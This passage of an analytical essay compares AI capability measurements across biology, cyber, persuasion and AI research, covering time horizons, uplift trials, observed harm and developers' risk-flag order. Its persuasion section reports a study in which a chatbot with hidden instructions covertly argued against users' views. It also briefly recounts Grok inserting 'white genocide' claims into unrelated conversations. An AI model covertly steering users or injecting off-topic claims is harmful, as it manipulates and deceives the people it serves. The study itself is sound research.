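Because models improve quickly, comparing domains is fairer with a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On hacking tasks from the security group Lyptus Research, its horizon was just over 3 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts it at about 38 hours on a set of machine learning problems. By these figures, the skills used in AI research are well ahead of cyber skills, the opposite of the order in which the flags appeared.

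That order depends on how much computation the testers allow. Lyptus first measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. When Lyptus repeated the failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. A similar gain for Opus 4.6 would remove most of the gap between its horizons on cybersecurity tasks and on METR's tasks. METR's tasks also include some cybersecurity, so the two measurements overlap.

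The estimates are uncertain even within one domain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But a plausible error in the human completion times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives Opus 4.6 a range of about 5 to 28 hours.

The choice of tasks matters more than either of these problems. A computer can check the results of METR's original tasks. Faisal describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons for the work their employees assign to AI. At 80 percent reliability, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or about 11 and 5 hours. If everyday company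 work represents AI research better than METR's tasks do, cyber may be ahead of AI research after all.

None of these measurements gives a time horizon for biology or persuasion, where longer tasks aren't necessarily harder.

### Measured uplift

Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI helped novices with computer-based biology problems. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds each worked under one condition. The AI users could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the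 novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

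Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69 percent of the group completed the cell culture task, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

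The trial took place between June and August 2025, when all three companies were raising their first flags or alerts for biology. It found no clear evidence that their models helped novices in a laboratory, though it doesn't rule out that AI doubled the novices' chances of success. Even the top of the estimated range is below 2.8, the highest uplift Anthropic had considered acceptable in its trial of written plans. Models from late 2026 may help more.

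In persuasion, the closest equivalent to uplift is what a campaign gains by replacing its human persuaders with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was 3.2 times as large.

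Those participants had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

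The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero.

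The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations because few offered an opening, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Low exposure explains only part of the result. Among people who received at least one hidden argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

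For AI research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The comparison was with an older AI model, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

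METR has also estimated how much AI sped up progress at a whole company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused at least half of the increase, AI raised the pace by at least 50 percent. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

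In controlled tests, the order is therefore biology, then persuasion, then AI research. Under more realistic conditions, the effect is clearest in AI research, and the effects in biology and persuasion are small or uncertain. Some of that difference comes from timing, because the laboratory trial used models more than a year older than those METR assessed at Anthropic. RAND found that novices can now solve difficult hacking challenges with AI agents, which suggests large uplift in cyber too, but this finding doesn't provide a comparable ratio.

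### Observed harm

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for cyber, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report as cited in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That paper also describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of their operations. According to foxphilip in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the safety report's 2025 edition had treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical.

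Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Defenders found these flaws, so the count doesn't measure harm. It doesn't clearly measure capability either, because spending on the search also rose and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

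At least one public incident has involved persuasion. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. In that case, nobody measured whether the claims changed anyone's mind. Victims of a cyberattack often discover it, but people may never notice that a chatbot has influenced them, so a count of known incidents will tend to underrepresent persuasion relative to cyberattacks.

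### The orders side by side

A dash means that the measurements described above don't provide a comparable figure.

| Scale | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion | AI research | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surpassed | 94% of virologists | No share; about 70% success on expert-level tasks | All 275 people assessed individually | Below Epoch AI's employee standard | Persuasion and biology, then probably cyber, then AI research |
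| Task length, Claude Opus 4.6 | — | About 3 hours | — | About 12 hours | AI research, then cyber |
| Uplift in controlled tests | 4.2 times | — | 3.2 times | 1.8 times, compared with older AI | Biology, persuasion, AI research |
| Uplift in realistic conditions | 1.4 times, possibly none | — | 0.034 standard deviations | About twice the earlier pace, mostly due to AI | AI research first; the others unclear |
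| Observed harm | — | Documented attacks | An incident of unknown effect | — | Cyber first; the others unclear |

Only the first row resembles the order of the flags, and it adds persuasion at or near the front.

### Why the scales don't settle the order

These measurements don't use the developers' thresholds, but each depends on a researcher's choice of test. By February 2026, the best models could do every basic hacking task in AISI's tests, but they still fail more than a quarter of the expert-level ones. A researcher who chose the basic tasks would therefore date cyber capability much earlier than one who chose the expert-level tasks.

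Equal proportional increases in task length don't mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Progress can therefore look faster in a domain where models are still moving through the easy range than in one where they have reached harder tasks.

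The experts aren't comparable across domains either. The experts in Zhang et al.'s comparison had 15 to 30 minutes for each biology question and could not consult colleagues. The debaters had three weeks' notice and strong financial incentives. The canvassers had years of experience, but probably not in typed conversation. METR's human testers average about five years of relevant experience but start each task without the background knowledge an employee would have.

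Tests also differ in how closely they resemble the harm. A working exploit for real software is much closer to an attack than a correct answer about virology is to a weapon. The estimated uplift was 4.2 in Zhang and colleagues' computer tests but 1.4 in the laboratory trial, although both used models of about the same age. In persuasion, the effect fell by a factor of ten when people could talk about whatever they liked. Cyber tests can also overstate the danger, particularly when the network has no defenders.

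Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index that doesn't depend on the developers' thresholds, though many of the scores come from the developers' own reports. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months.

### Which parts of the flag order survive?

AI models were already persuasive before any flag led to stronger safeguards. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Anthropic's first biology flag came in May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore raised no persuasion flag because they had no threshold for it, not because their models persuade poorly. Google DeepMind did have a threshold, and its models stayed below the alert level. That is compatible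 with the experiments, because a model can be persuasive in a 14-minute conversation without being able to cause severe harm to a country. AI's lead over people also shrank with time. Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, its effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

Whether biology came before cyber depends on whether one compares knowledge or practical results. By early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the average expert on virology questions, while no model had completed an expert-level hacking challenge. On this comparison, the flags came in the right order, but it sets answering questions correctly against carrying out a successful attack. In practical work, cyber was probably ahead. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks by late 2025, up from just over a tenth in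 early 2024. In the laboratory trial in summer 2025, about 5 percent of novices with AI finished the core tasks, no higher a share than among novices without it.

AI research comes last if the standard is replacing a skilled researcher, as in Anthropic's automation threshold, but not if it is the length of well-defined technical tasks AI can complete or AI's effect on the pace of a company's work. Both of these measures were already changing before November 2026, so the AI research flags are a poor guide to when AI began to affect AI research.
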